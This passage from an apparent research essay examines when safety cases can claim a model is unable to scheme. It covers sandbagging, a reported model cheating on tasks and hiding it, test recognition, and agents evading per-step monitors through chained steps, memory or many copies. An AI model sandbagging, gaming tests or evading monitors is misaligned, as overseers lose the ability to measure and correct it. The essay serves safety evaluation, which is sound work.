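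The benign models sometimes improved too. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Such improvements make sandbagging harder to detect, but they matter less for an inability argument. A developer making that argument doesn't have to know whether a model was sandbagging before the training, only that it fails afterwards. If the training also teaches the model something new, the score will overestimate the original model's ability, which is safer than underestimating it.

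Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term remedy, with several reservations. They studied only one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice game. Their tests had clear right answers, but a test of long-term deception may have many good solutions, so a single example might be much less informative. The red team trained the sandbaggers directly. A model that sandbagged because of its own goals might be easier to catch, since it could reveal its reasoning, or harder, if it adapted to the testers' methods.

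### Eleven hours or 270

Even a model that tries hard can be difficult to measure if it breaks the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found this when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task didn't allow.

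METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model on the same tasks. Suppose a developer argued that a model needs a time horizon of at least 50 hours to carry out a certain kind of sabotage. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall short of that threshold under METR's usual method but meet it under both of the other estimates.

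None of the three treatments is obviously right. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have solved the task honestly. Discarding such runs is closest to Harding and Sharadin's approach, since the model was arguably not attempting the intended task. But discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

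METR does not regard any of the estimates as robust. It concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond the state of the art, relying instead on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI progress. This is a reasonable way to judge overall ability, but it would be much less reassuring for an argument that depends on the model lacking one particular skill.

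A run that is scored as a failure of programming skill because the model cheated may also show that the model can get round restrictions, which is close to what a test for scheming is meant to detect. METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, so a developer who recorded the cheating only as zeros would lose relevant evidence.

### Recognising the test

METR also observed substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could act as a natural password. A model that underperforms whenever it sees signs of a test would show its full capabilities to everyone except the evaluators. The signs could be subtle. Oak reacted to the number of spaces in its instructions, and Greenblatt and colleagues got similar results when they replaced their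 passwords with differences in formatting.

Evaluation awareness removes one of the easier ways to rule out sandbagging, which is to argue that the model doesn't know when to do it. But a model that recognises a test may still do its best, and the Gemini models described earlier usually behaved more safely when they noticed they were being tested.

METR had access to the model's raw chain of thought, which makes reasoning of this kind easier to notice. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was fairly open, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. OpenAI had avoided training the model on its chain of thought in ways that would encourage it to hide its intentions. METR said it might be more worried about a future model that showed far fewer bad tendencies, since that model might have learned to evade detection. Similarly, if the next model never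 mentions being tested, it may not detect the tests, or it may no longer need to write the thought down.

METR's agreement with OpenAI required the company to approve the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### What a failure supports after strong elicitation

Balesni and colleagues think strong elicitation should use the best available scaffolds, repeatedly find and correct the model's mistakes, and include fine-tuning on correct solutions wherever possible. If a model still fails, an evaluator can make a fairly specific claim, for example that the model passed fewer than 5% of the held-out tasks, with ten attempts at each, after training on 200 solutions by experienced security engineers.

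To conclude "cannot" from this, the evaluator has to show that no user or scaffold in the intended setting is likely to do better, that the engineers were at least as good as the model could be, and that the model did not resist the training. If customers can fine-tune the model, the claim must also cover any capability their fine-tuning could bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of capability would not be enough here, because it includes only what a reasonable prompt could reveal.

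Better elicitation can only partly rule out an ability, because the model might be sandbagging. Suppose a developer starts with a 50% probability that a model has some ability, and that a model without it always fails the test. Suppose also that 10% of models with the ability would sandbag successfully whatever the testers did, and that ordinary elicitation mistakes would hide it in 20% of the rest, so 28% of models with the ability would fail. After a failure, the probability that the model has the ability is about 22% (0.28 ÷ 1.28). If better prompts and training reduce the ordinary mistakes from 20% to 2%, the probability falls to about 11%, and eliminating them would lower it only to about 9%. Whether it can fall further depends on whether models can keep sandbagging despite the training.

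Evaluators can best measure a model's abilities when the tasks are short, the answers are easy to check, and experts can demonstrate the tasks well. Tests of factual knowledge about biology or computer security often meet these conditions. Tests of stealth usually don't, because the tasks are long and good demonstrators are rare. The developer also can't assume that the model is incapable of sandbagging. If a model fails such a test, the evaluator can conclude that the methods they tried didn't elicit the ability, but they need separate evidence that the model wasn't holding back to conclude that it lacks the ability.

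## Scaffolding that supplies the missing component

A test of a model can be accurate and still mislead people about the product built around it. GPT-2 has no audio input, but a programmer could connect it to software that transcribes speech, and the combined system would respond to spoken questions. It wouldn't matter to the user that GPT-2 itself still can't process audio.

A model can lack a capability needed for scheming while another part of the deployed system supplies it. That part is usually the scaffold, but it can also be a document, an employee or another AI agent. This problem differs from the elicitation gap, where testers underestimate the model itself.

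Each premise of an inability argument can be about either the model or the whole system. If the necessity premise is that the model must have the component, it is false whenever the scaffold can provide a substitute. If it is that the system must have the component, it may well be true, but tests of the model alone then don't support the absence premise. A developer who writes "the AI" in both premises can easily switch between the two meanings without noticing.

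### Eleven components

According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the DeepMind case leaves unclear whether its claim is about the model's weights, the model with a scaffold, or the full deployment, including the people. The reviewers therefore drew up their own description of a realistic internal deployment. It has eleven components in four layers:

- **Human governance:** the person who sets the task, and the person who reviews the work and can intervene.
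- **Orchestration:** the software that runs the model in repeated steps, the software that assembles its prompt, and the memory.
- **Inference:** the language model.
- **Control and execution:** the access rules, the gateway to tools, the safety monitors, the logs and the procedure for handling incidents.

DeepMind's situational awareness tests ran the model as an agent on a Linux system, which requires at least a simple scaffold, so the reviewers' statement that DeepMind's tests cover only the language model is slightly too strong. But the tests left out much of what a deployed agent would have, such as memory that persists between sessions.

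The reviewers argue that if the deployment supplies some of the situational awareness and stealth, a model could cause severe harm with less of each than the tests check for. In one passage, they describe the DeepMind case as requiring top human-level situational awareness, when it required only a basic level. Correcting this helps their argument, because a prompt can supply basic knowledge more easily than expert knowledge.

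Suppose a covert plan depends on ten facts about the deployment, and the model has an independent 30% chance of working out each one. Its chance of getting all ten is about 1 in 170,000 (0.3¹⁰). If the prompt and retrieved documents contain eight of the facts, the model has to work out only two, and its chance rises to 9%.

### Knowledge of the situation

Suppose testers ask a model where it is running and who checks its work, and it guesses wrong every time. A bank then deploys it with a system prompt, the instructions that an operator places before a conversation. In the prompt, the bank tells the model that it is the payments team's coding assistant and that a senior engineer called Priya reviews its changes. The model now knows both facts because it read them in the prompt, though it is no better at inferring its situation than it was during the test.

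Operators have good reasons to describe the deployment in the prompt, since an assistant that knows which team it works for is more useful. The model can also pick up facts from search results, error messages and the files it works on. A model that has only general knowledge from training, such as the fact that companies evaluate AI systems, could therefore get the specific facts from its deployment.

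Software can therefore supply almost all the facts about the situation, but is less good at supplying the ability to use them. Phuong and colleagues included both in their definition of situational awareness. Most of their tests required the model to act on an obstacle it had noticed, so a model that knew all about the bank might still fail them.

Testers could check whether a model fails because it lacks information or because it lacks some other capability by running each test twice, with and without the relevant facts in the prompt. If the model fails only when the facts are missing, an ordinary system prompt could remove the inability. If it fails both times, the inability is more likely to persist in deployment.

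### Memory across sessions

Without external memory, a language model starts each session with no record of the previous ones. An agent might learn in March who reviews its work and in June that this person is about to go on leave. If the scaffold stores both facts, the agent can combine them. The reviewers point out that a test lasting one session will miss awareness that builds up this way.

Memory could also make a model's goals more stable. Balesni and colleagues think the most worrying schemers would have goals that stay the same across interactions, probably because training has encoded them in the weights. They expect less consistent schemers to be a more local threat that is easier to mitigate. But an agent that picked up a goal during one task could write it down and read it at the start of the next, without any change to its weights.

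Computers store text reliably, so the difficulty is in choosing what to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, shows how much this choice can matter by comparing one model's scores with two scaffolds, which ARC Prize calls harnesses. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a solution.

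With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward notes that it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning between requests and compacted long conversations, so that the model could reuse its earlier work. On the same set of games, which ARC Prize calls Semi-Private, the best scores were 62.7% with the first harness and 99.9% with the second. These come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is fairer to compare the scores within each row:

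| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap ranges from 36 percentage points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort. If an evaluator had to judge whether the model could score 50% on these games, results from the Standard harness would suggest that it couldn't at three of the six settings, while results from the Provider Adapter harness would show that it could at all six.

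These scores measure puzzle solving, not scheming. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real situations. The gap might be much smaller or larger on a test of stealth, and nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement.

OpenAI had reported a similar effect two months earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

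OpenAI has a commercial interest in high scores, and it did not report how much each change contributed. But ARC Prize ran its own comparison on a newer model and found a gap in the same direction.

The better harness may have supplied nothing new, because it only stopped discarding the model's own thoughts. In that case, tests with the first harness underestimated the model, and the gap is a failure of elicitation. Either way, a developer who tested the model with the first harness and sold it with the second would be wrong about the product.

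The better harness also made the model harder for outsiders to check. ARC Prize could read the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote for itself in the Standard harness, but not the reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserved. OpenAI can presumably read that reasoning, since it gave METR the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. For a customer who can't read the reasoning, any scheming in it would be hidden in Balesni and colleagues' sense.

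### Long plans

A scaffold can divide a long task into steps, keep a list of what remains, and send the model back to correct its mistakes. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time has about an 8% chance of completing 50 steps without an error (0.95⁵⁰). If the scaffold catches and repairs four out of five errors, the failure rate per step falls to 1% and the chance of success rises to about 61% (0.99⁵⁰), even though the model itself is no more reliable.

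Researchers measured gains of this kind well before the current generation of agents. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed techniques that improve a model after its initial training, including better prompts, tools and scaffolds. They compared the techniques by estimating the factor by which the computing power used in initial training would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If a model using a technique performs as well as one trained with five times as much computing power but not using it, the gain is 5.

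One group of researchers had a model write 100 solutions to each mathematics problem and trained a second model to pick the best one. With this technique, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that didn't use it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much computing power to train, so the technique improved performance by more than a 26-fold increase in training computing power would have.

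Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5. Davidson and colleagues have little confidence in any single estimate because they took their figures from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that made the techniques look good.

A gain could rarely be calculated for agent scaffolds. On one programming benchmark, a scaffold that explored many possible solutions had a gain above 10, at roughly 80 times the usual cost of running the model. But many agent tasks require the system to run code, browse the web or store memories, and a bare language model can't do these things however much training it has had, so there is no larger model to compare with and the gain is undefined. This is the most troubling case for an inability argument, because a developer who forecasts danger from the size of training runs would not anticipate these abilities.

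Many of the gains in planning and problem solving depended on being able to check the model's work. Programming scaffolds can run the code, and in the mathematics example the second model had learned from solutions that were marked right or wrong. A covert plan rarely allows such checks. An agent can't run a program to find out whether its supervisor has become suspicious, and it may not get another attempt if the first one fails. Software can therefore keep track of a long plan quite well, but it can supply much less of the judgement about how people will react.

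Davidson and colleagues also observed that larger models often benefit more from these techniques. Asking a model to reason step by step helped large models more than small ones, and the small versions of one tool-using model struggled to learn tool use. A scaffold that did nothing for one model may therefore help a larger successor a great deal.

### Covert action

The reviewers argue that scaffolding can supply part of a model's stealth too. An agent might take a series of steps that each look harmless but together achieve something no overseer would have approved. Monitors that examine each step separately would not raise an alarm. The reviewers attribute this stealth to the scaffold, which lets the agent chain the steps together, and not to any special skill at hiding.

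Several agents could have the same effect. The reviewers suggest that many copies of a model, each with only the permissions it needs for its task, might together have access to most of a company's network, even though no single copy would look like a threat.

This is the least convincing of the four substitutions. A scaffold built for honest work doesn't choose a harmful series of steps, so the model would still need to plan one, which is part of what a test of stealth should measure. Scaffolds also keep logs, which can make an agent easier to watch than a human employee. A monitor that examined whole sessions might remove much of the advantage a scaffold gives. The reviewers' claim is an untested judgement about how such a system could behave.

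But the developer can't simply dismiss the claim. Matching the best humans at stealth is a high threshold, and a scaffold only has to make up the difference between that level and what the model can do alone.

### Testing the whole system

The reviewers recommend testing the deployed agent with its surrounding software, or limiting the claim to the model that the developer tested. The first option is better for anyone deciding whether to use the product, because the second, though honest, doesn't support that decision.

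A test of the whole system should, however, switch off the monitors and access restrictions. If the agent fails because a monitor blocks it, the result is evidence that the controls work, not that the agent lacks the ability. The testers should switch on everything that helps the agent, such as its memory, documents and tools. They should also fill the memory with what an agent would have accumulated after months of work, because a newly installed agent's memory is empty.

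Testing a model with every scaffold it will use is feasible for one internal deployment but much harder for a model with thousands of customers. Three system prompts, four kinds of memory and ten sets of tools make 120 combinations. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available, which avoids trying every combination. But the best scaffold for programming may not be the best one for deception, and developers have had far more practice building scaffolds for programming.

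### Leaving a margin

Because somebody may build a better scaffold after the tests, Davidson and colleagues also suggest a safety buffer, which means the developer takes precautions at a lower level of capability than the one it considers dangerous. Their example is a 2023 Anthropic policy under which a task counted as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and the threshold was met once the model passed half of the tasks.

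It is hard to know how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer considered a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 dangerous and left a margin of 20 points, so it would act at 30%. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra would have crossed that line at every setting except low effort, where it scored 17.5%. At that setting, the developer would have cleared a system that could score 98% with the other harness. The two scores differ by about 80 points, which is more than any possible margin below a 50% threshold.

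Scaffolds won't always make this much difference. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining several enhancements for the same task, but they had too little data to confirm this and didn't know whether the total improvement had a ceiling. A developer could base the margin on the score gains that better scaffolds have produced on similar tasks, but nobody has published those measurements for tests of stealth.

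### Fixing the scaffold

A developer can claim that a model cannot scheme within one specified scaffold, instead of allowing for every possible scaffold. The claim would then cover a specific model with a specific prompt, memory and set of tools, and would no longer apply if any of them changed. This works well for narrow products, such as a model that sorts invoices, cannot run code and keeps no memory between invoices, because their components will probably be the same next month.

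The approach is much less reliable for agents because, as Balesni and colleagues warn, highly autonomous systems could gain tools that nobody meant to give them. An agent that can write and run code can extend its own scaffold. In another part of ARC Prize's study, GPT-6 Astra could run code in an isolated environment. It built its own tools for each game, including planners, search programs and persistent notes, and wrote small software libraries for the more complicated games. ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of the environment. The model gained these tools without breaking any rule, so a list of the tools the developer had installed would have been out of date within one game.

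A developer may also wrongly assume that a model gets no help from other agents. METR (2026) reported in August that roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate with one another. If an inability claim assumes that each agent works alone, the developer has to show that the isolation holds, and evidence of that is evidence about control. Balesni and colleagues' list of ways to keep control measures effective includes preventing copies of a system from sharing what they learn.

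The developer can also promise to repeat the tests whenever the scaffold changes, but it can only do this for changes it knows about, and many enhancements are cheap enough for outsiders to make. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing power to train GPT-4, and found that adapting a model to a new technique sometimes cost less than 0.01% as much as training it. For GPT-4, that would be under $5,000.

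If customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor what they do with it and cut off risky uses. Davidson and colleagues think this would reduce the need for large margins and exhaustive testing. But it is another control measure, and the developer can't rely on it once people can download the weights.

Memory makes it hard to say what counts as a change. When an agent keeps notes, the system around it changes slightly after every session, even though nobody has touched the software. A developer can't repeat the tests each time, so it has to decide in advance how much an agent may learn before the old results no longer apply.

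## Partial capability that tests miss

The premise that a model lacks a capability can be false even if nobody changes the model, its scaffold or its memory, because the model may already have part of the capability. It might hide a change from reviewers once in 500 tries, or only when writing code, or it might manage four of the five steps in a covert plan. A safety case that records all of these as "absent" leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

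On their first reading, the outside reviewers of the DeepMind case questioned its assumption that an AI either can scheme or cannot, "whereas in practice capability might be partial" (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*). They add that they might have developed the point further with more time.

### Three ways to have part of an ability

**Rare success.** The danger from a model that seldom succeeds depends on how often it can try. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks and uses two measures of success over repeated runs. Pass@k counts a task as solved if at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k counts it only if all k do. A model with a 10% chance of success on each run has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten runs, but only a one in 10 billion chance of ten successes. Pass^k matters to customers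 who want a reliable assistant, but an argument that a model cannot scheme has to be based on pass@k, with k set to the number of attempts the model could make in deployment.

A model can also succeed more often when more money is spent on running it. In a July note on ability metrics, METR (2026) observes that a score at one fixed level of spending is enough for most purposes if scores soon level off as spending increases, but less useful if they keep rising.

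A model that succeeds 20% of the time in each of five domains has the same average success rate as a model that always succeeds in one domain and never in the other four. If that one domain is programming and the developer plans to sell a coding agent, the second model is five times as likely to succeed at the agent's tasks.

A model that can do every step of a plan except one will fail the whole task every time testers run it, but will succeed once a scaffold, an employee or another agent supplies the missing step. A score for the whole task also hides how close a model is to succeeding. On a 20-step task, raising a model's success rate on each step from 80% to 95% raises its completion rate from about 1% to about 36%. Balesni and colleagues cite research suggesting that some apparently sudden jumps in ability come from metrics that hide gradual improvement.

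### What 100 failures show

If a model succeeds on each attempt with probability p, it fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after n straight failures is the value at which this probability falls to 5%. For 100 trials, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/100), or 2.95%. For n trials, the bound is roughly 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

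An upper bound of 3% on the success rate still allows about 300 successes in 10,000 attempts. To keep the chance of any success in 10,000 attempts below 1%, the success rate has to be below about one in a million (0.01 ÷ 10,000). Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low takes about 3 million trials without a success.

Running 3 million trials is expensive but possible for a short task that a computer can score. At ten minutes per trial, they would take 57 years on one machine, or about three weeks on 1,000 machines. Running that many isn't realistic for a test in which the model has to deceive a person.

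The success rate may be lower than this bound, and may well be zero. A model that cannot deceive at all would fail 100 tests of deception and then fail the next 10,000 attempts too. The right conclusion from 100 failures therefore depends on which other explanations are plausible. For example, an evaluator might think it equally likely that a model is completely unable to do a task and that it succeeds one time in 1,000. A model that succeeds one time in 1,000 will fail 100 trials in a row about 90% of the time, so the failures raise the evaluator's confidence in inability only from 50% to 52.5%. The evaluator should still expect a 47.5% chance of at least one success over 10,000 further attempts.

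A model that succeeds one time in ten would almost never fail 100 times in a row. A hundred failures are therefore good evidence that a model doesn't succeed often, but very weak evidence that it never succeeds.

### Are the trials like the attempts?

The 3 ÷ n rule assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble attempts in deployment. Trials aren't independent if they share a cause of failure. Suppose one prompt wording in 20 always works and the others never do. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and runs it 100 times has a 95% chance of seeing only failures, and might then report an upper bound of 3%, although the true success rate across wordings is 5%. Because all 100 trials use the same wording, they provide no more evidence about the success rate across wordings than a single trial would.

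A scheming model would also choose when to act. It could wait for a tired reviewer or an unusually large change, so its attempts might succeed more often than the average trial. But it would also make fewer attempts. If it acts on one opportunity in 100, 10,000 opportunities give it only 100 attempts, and a 3% bound on the success rate still allows three successes.

Defenders of inability arguments can also reply that 10,000 attempts at covert action are unrealistic, because overseers may catch a failed attempt and end the series. This is a good reply if they catch most failures. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and c the chance that a failed attempt leads the overseers to shut the agent down for good. The chance that the agent succeeds before they do so is

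s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × c)

If s, the agent's success rate per attempt, is at the 3% bound, its chance of succeeding before it is caught is 3% if overseers catch every failure, 24% if they catch one in ten, and 76% if they catch one in 100. The lower catch rates are plausible because many failed attempts at covert action would look like ordinary mistakes.

The shutdown also has to apply to every copy of the model. If overseers catch every failure but remove only the copy responsible, 20 copies that each make one attempt with a 3% chance of success have a 46% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.97²⁰). In any case, a developer who uses this reply is again making a control argument.

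### Multiplying the steps

If nobody can run 3 million trials, testing the steps separately might help. Phuong and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, a Google DeepMind paper that predates the one on stealth. Testers first run the whole task several times. If the agent never succeeds, they split the task into milestones that must be reached in order, start the agent from a prepared state before each milestone, and estimate its chance of reaching it. They then multiply these chances to estimate the agent's chance of completing the whole task.

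*Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* describes a task with two milestones, each of which the agent reaches one time in 20. Its chance of completing the task is 1/20 × 1/20, or one in 400. In 100 runs of the whole task, about 95 would fail at the first milestone and provide no data on the second. Testing each milestone separately 100 times takes roughly the same effort and gives a steadier estimate, with a variance 9.5 times lower in a simulation.

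The bounds can be very low. Phuong and colleagues tested two early Gemini models on a task called "Implement paper", which had four milestones. Each model failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone. From each model's 40 failures, they calculated an upper bound of less than one in 2,700 on the chance that a single run of the task would succeed. Getting a similar bound from runs of the whole task would take about 10,000 failures. The two bounds aren't quite equivalent, because Phuong and colleagues' calculation starts from an assumption about how likely each success rate was before the tests. But most of the reduction in runs comes from multiplying the chances of success at the four milestones.

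### Testing the milestone method

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (2024), Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked the method on ten tasks that agents could sometimes complete, so they could compare its estimates with actual success rates. The agents used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, and the tasks included debugging a program and following clues through a series of folders. The researchers ran each task 100 times from start to finish and tested each milestone 100 times.

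They scored the full runs in two ways. Under strict grading, the agent had to submit the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under outcome grading, only the final answer mattered. The results for four of the tasks were:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper bound | Success rate, strict grading | Success rate, outcome grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
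| Scavenger hunt | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |

Under strict grading, the method worked well on nine of the ten tasks. Under outcome grading, seven tasks had success rates above the upper bound. Two of those seven exceeded it by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance with 100 runs, but the gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too large to be chance. Outcome grading is the relevant kind for a safety case, because an agent that corrupts a company's invoice data does the same harm whether or not it followed the expected route.

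Agents found routes that the milestones left out. They could reach some milestones in a different order, or skip one and guess. In one task, a blind guess was right one time in 12. One agent solved a running-speed problem by working in marathons per hour, though the milestone was written in kilometres per hour. Counting a milestone as necessary is therefore an assumption, and when it is false, the estimate of capability is too low. This error is dangerous for an inability argument because it can make a capable model look incapable.

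The method was also unreliable on the agent script, the only task that agents rarely completed. Only seven of 100 runs reached its first milestone, all with poor solutions. Starting the tests of the second milestone from those solutions gave an estimated success rate of 0.1%, while starting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate was 1% under strict grading, but this is uncertain because it comes from a single success. The other nine tasks all had success rates of at least 20%, so the study is much better evidence about unexpected routes than about rare success.

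When an agent can't get past a milestone, an expert chooses its actions in Phuong and colleagues' method. At each step the model produces several possible actions, ranked by the probability it assigns them, and the expert picks the first that seems to make progress. Choosing the action in position i multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 ÷ (i × (i + 1)), so even choosing the top-ranked action halves it. On a task of repeatedly doubling a number, the agent succeeded 96% of the time, but the expert method gave an estimate of 0.4%, because halving the estimate once for each of the task's eight milestones gives 1 ÷ 256. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the method is unreliable for decisions about safety and suggest adapting techniques that engineers and scientists use to simulate rare events.

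### What a failure erases

A developer also needs to get from one run of a task to the many attempts an agent might make. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that this depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They reanalyse the "Implement paper" record, counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, and ask how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. At 97.5% confidence, the answers are:

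- 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof;
- 10 attempts if the agent keeps every milestone it has reached.

The gap arises because an agent that loses its progress needs four successes in a row, while an agent that keeps it needs four in total. The 40 failures are consistent with a success rate of about 8.8% at each milestone. At that rate, an agent that loses its progress has about a one in 17,000 chance of four successes in a row each time it starts. An agent that keeps its progress and makes 169 attempts can expect about 15 successes, so it is almost certain to get the four it needs.

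Many covert plans would let the agent keep its progress. An agent that gets a permission it shouldn't have may still have it the next day, and an agent with a memory can write down what it has learned about its reviewers. Testers then need much more evidence. For a four-step task, a million attempts and an acceptable risk of one in 10,000, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate that testers would need about 1,200 failures if the agent loses its progress and about 16 million if the agent keeps it.

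Both figures rest on the assumption that the tests cap the agent's chance of success at each milestone, regardless of what happened at earlier ones. A single hidden cause could make this false. For example, an agent might pass all four milestones whenever it thinks of a certain tool, and none of them otherwise. If it thinks of the tool 5% of the time, its chance of completing the task is 5%, but multiplying the four 5% pass rates together gives a figure 8,000 times too low. Without any assumption about such causes, the 40 failures in the "Implement paper" record support a bound of only about 9%, the same as 40 failed runs of the whole task would. The tests cannot show whether the assumption holds. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that no other route to the goal exists, which is the assumption that failed in Højmark and colleagues' experiments.

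Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe two methods that don't use milestones. One, by Wang and colleagues (2026), samples whole conversations to bound the probability of a catastrophic response. It uses ordinary confidence intervals for a success rate, so 100 conversations without a catastrophic response still leave an upper bound of about 3%. The other, by Davidov and colleagues (2026), predicts how many outputs a model will produce before its first unsafe one.

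### Pass marks

Somebody has to choose the pass mark that turns a graded result into a yes or no. One defeater the DeepMind reviewers list is that the threshold for situational awareness was arbitrary. Moving the pass mark raises the threshold dilemma again.

A pass mark for a whole set of tests can also hide one strong ability. The 50% rule for visible scheming would do this if a model passed only the test closest to real scheming. Adding a pass mark for each task doesn't solve the problem. The 2023 Anthropic policy described earlier required a 10% success rate to pass a task, and set the overall pass mark at half of the tasks. A model that succeeded 9% of the time on every task would have passed none of them, although it would have had an 85% chance of succeeding at any given task at least once in 20 attempts. A model that always succeeded on only 49 of 100 tasks would also have stayed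 below the overall pass mark.

Scoring each important test separately and reporting the highest score alongside the average would be safer. This will produce false alarms. If a model has a 5% success rate on each of 20 tests and takes each test five times, there is a 37% chance that it will succeed at least twice on at least one of them and appear to have a success rate of at least 40% there. The developer can check for a false alarm by running that test many more times. This takes some computing time, but missing an ability could undermine the whole safety case.

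### How good are the best people?

Some pass marks, such as "top human-level" stealth in the DeepMind case, rest on the scores of a few people.

A small group of volunteers is unlikely to include the best people. Ten volunteers chosen at random have about a 10% chance of including someone from the top 1%, and it takes about 300 to raise that chance to 95%. Underestimating the best human performance in this way is fairly harmless for an inability argument, because a model that does worse than the best volunteer also does worse than the best people in the world.

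Luck causes the opposite error. If ten people each take four tests and have a 50% chance of passing each one, there is a 48% chance that at least one person will pass all four. The developer might then set "top human level" at 100% and conclude that a model with a 75% success rate falls well short of it, even though the model is better than everyone in the group.

Average scores are uncertain as well. If five people average 60% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the usual 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 29% to 91%, so a model that scores 45% could be well above or well below the average person. More volunteers would narrow the interval, but they also need the relevant skills, because ten office workers are a poor guide to what a skilled fraudster can do.

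### What to write instead of "absent"

A report should state an upper bound on the success rate, the domain in which testers measured it, and the number of attempts for which the resulting risk is acceptable. For example, the factory agent's developer might write that the agent tried 3,000 times to conceal a fault in a written maintenance report and failed every time. The trials used varied prompts, and the agent had the tools it will have in the factory. If attempts are independent and resemble the trials, the agent's success rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, so the chance of any success in ten attempts is below 1%.

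The report should list concealment in conversation and concealment in sensor logs as untested, unless the developer has separate results for them. It should also state whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure, which steps it can already do, and what evidence there is that it wasn't underperforming on purpose.

A factory that gives the agent ten opportunities to conceal a fault could then use the result directly. If a factory gives it 10,000 opportunities, the same 3,000 failures are consistent with about ten successful concealments.

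## When an inability argument expires

The factory agent's 3,000 failures are evidence about one version of the agent. If the developer installs a better model six months later, nobody knows whether the new agent would fail too. The necessity premise may still hold after the upgrade, although a faster or cleverer agent might manage without the component. The absence premise needs an expiry date because it describes what one system could do at the time of testing.

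### Capabilities that developers want

An inability argument can expire because of the developer's own work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes it as a fundamental concern that, until the next round of tests, the developer will be working to give its models many of the abilities they lack according to the safety case.

The reviewers explain why these abilities are worth building. Situational awareness helps an agent do useful work without supervision. Stealth draws on creativity, structured thinking and planning, all of which customers want. Deception requires a theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and believe, which a chatbot also needs to see what a confused user has misunderstood.

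An inability claim concerns what a model could do with its skills, so better planning can undermine the claim even if developers don't want stealth and never train the model to hide anything. Suppose an upgrade teaches the factory agent to schedule repairs around the manager's calendar and to put urgent news in the reports she reads most carefully. The agent then also knows which reports she skims, and it could leave a fault out of those with the least risk of her noticing.

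The reviewers recommend that a developer explain why it expects the argument to stay valid despite this work, and state what behaviour would show that it is no longer valid. Giving that explanation is awkward for a company that is confident in its research, because it may amount to predicting that the research will go slowly.

### Validity periods and retest triggers

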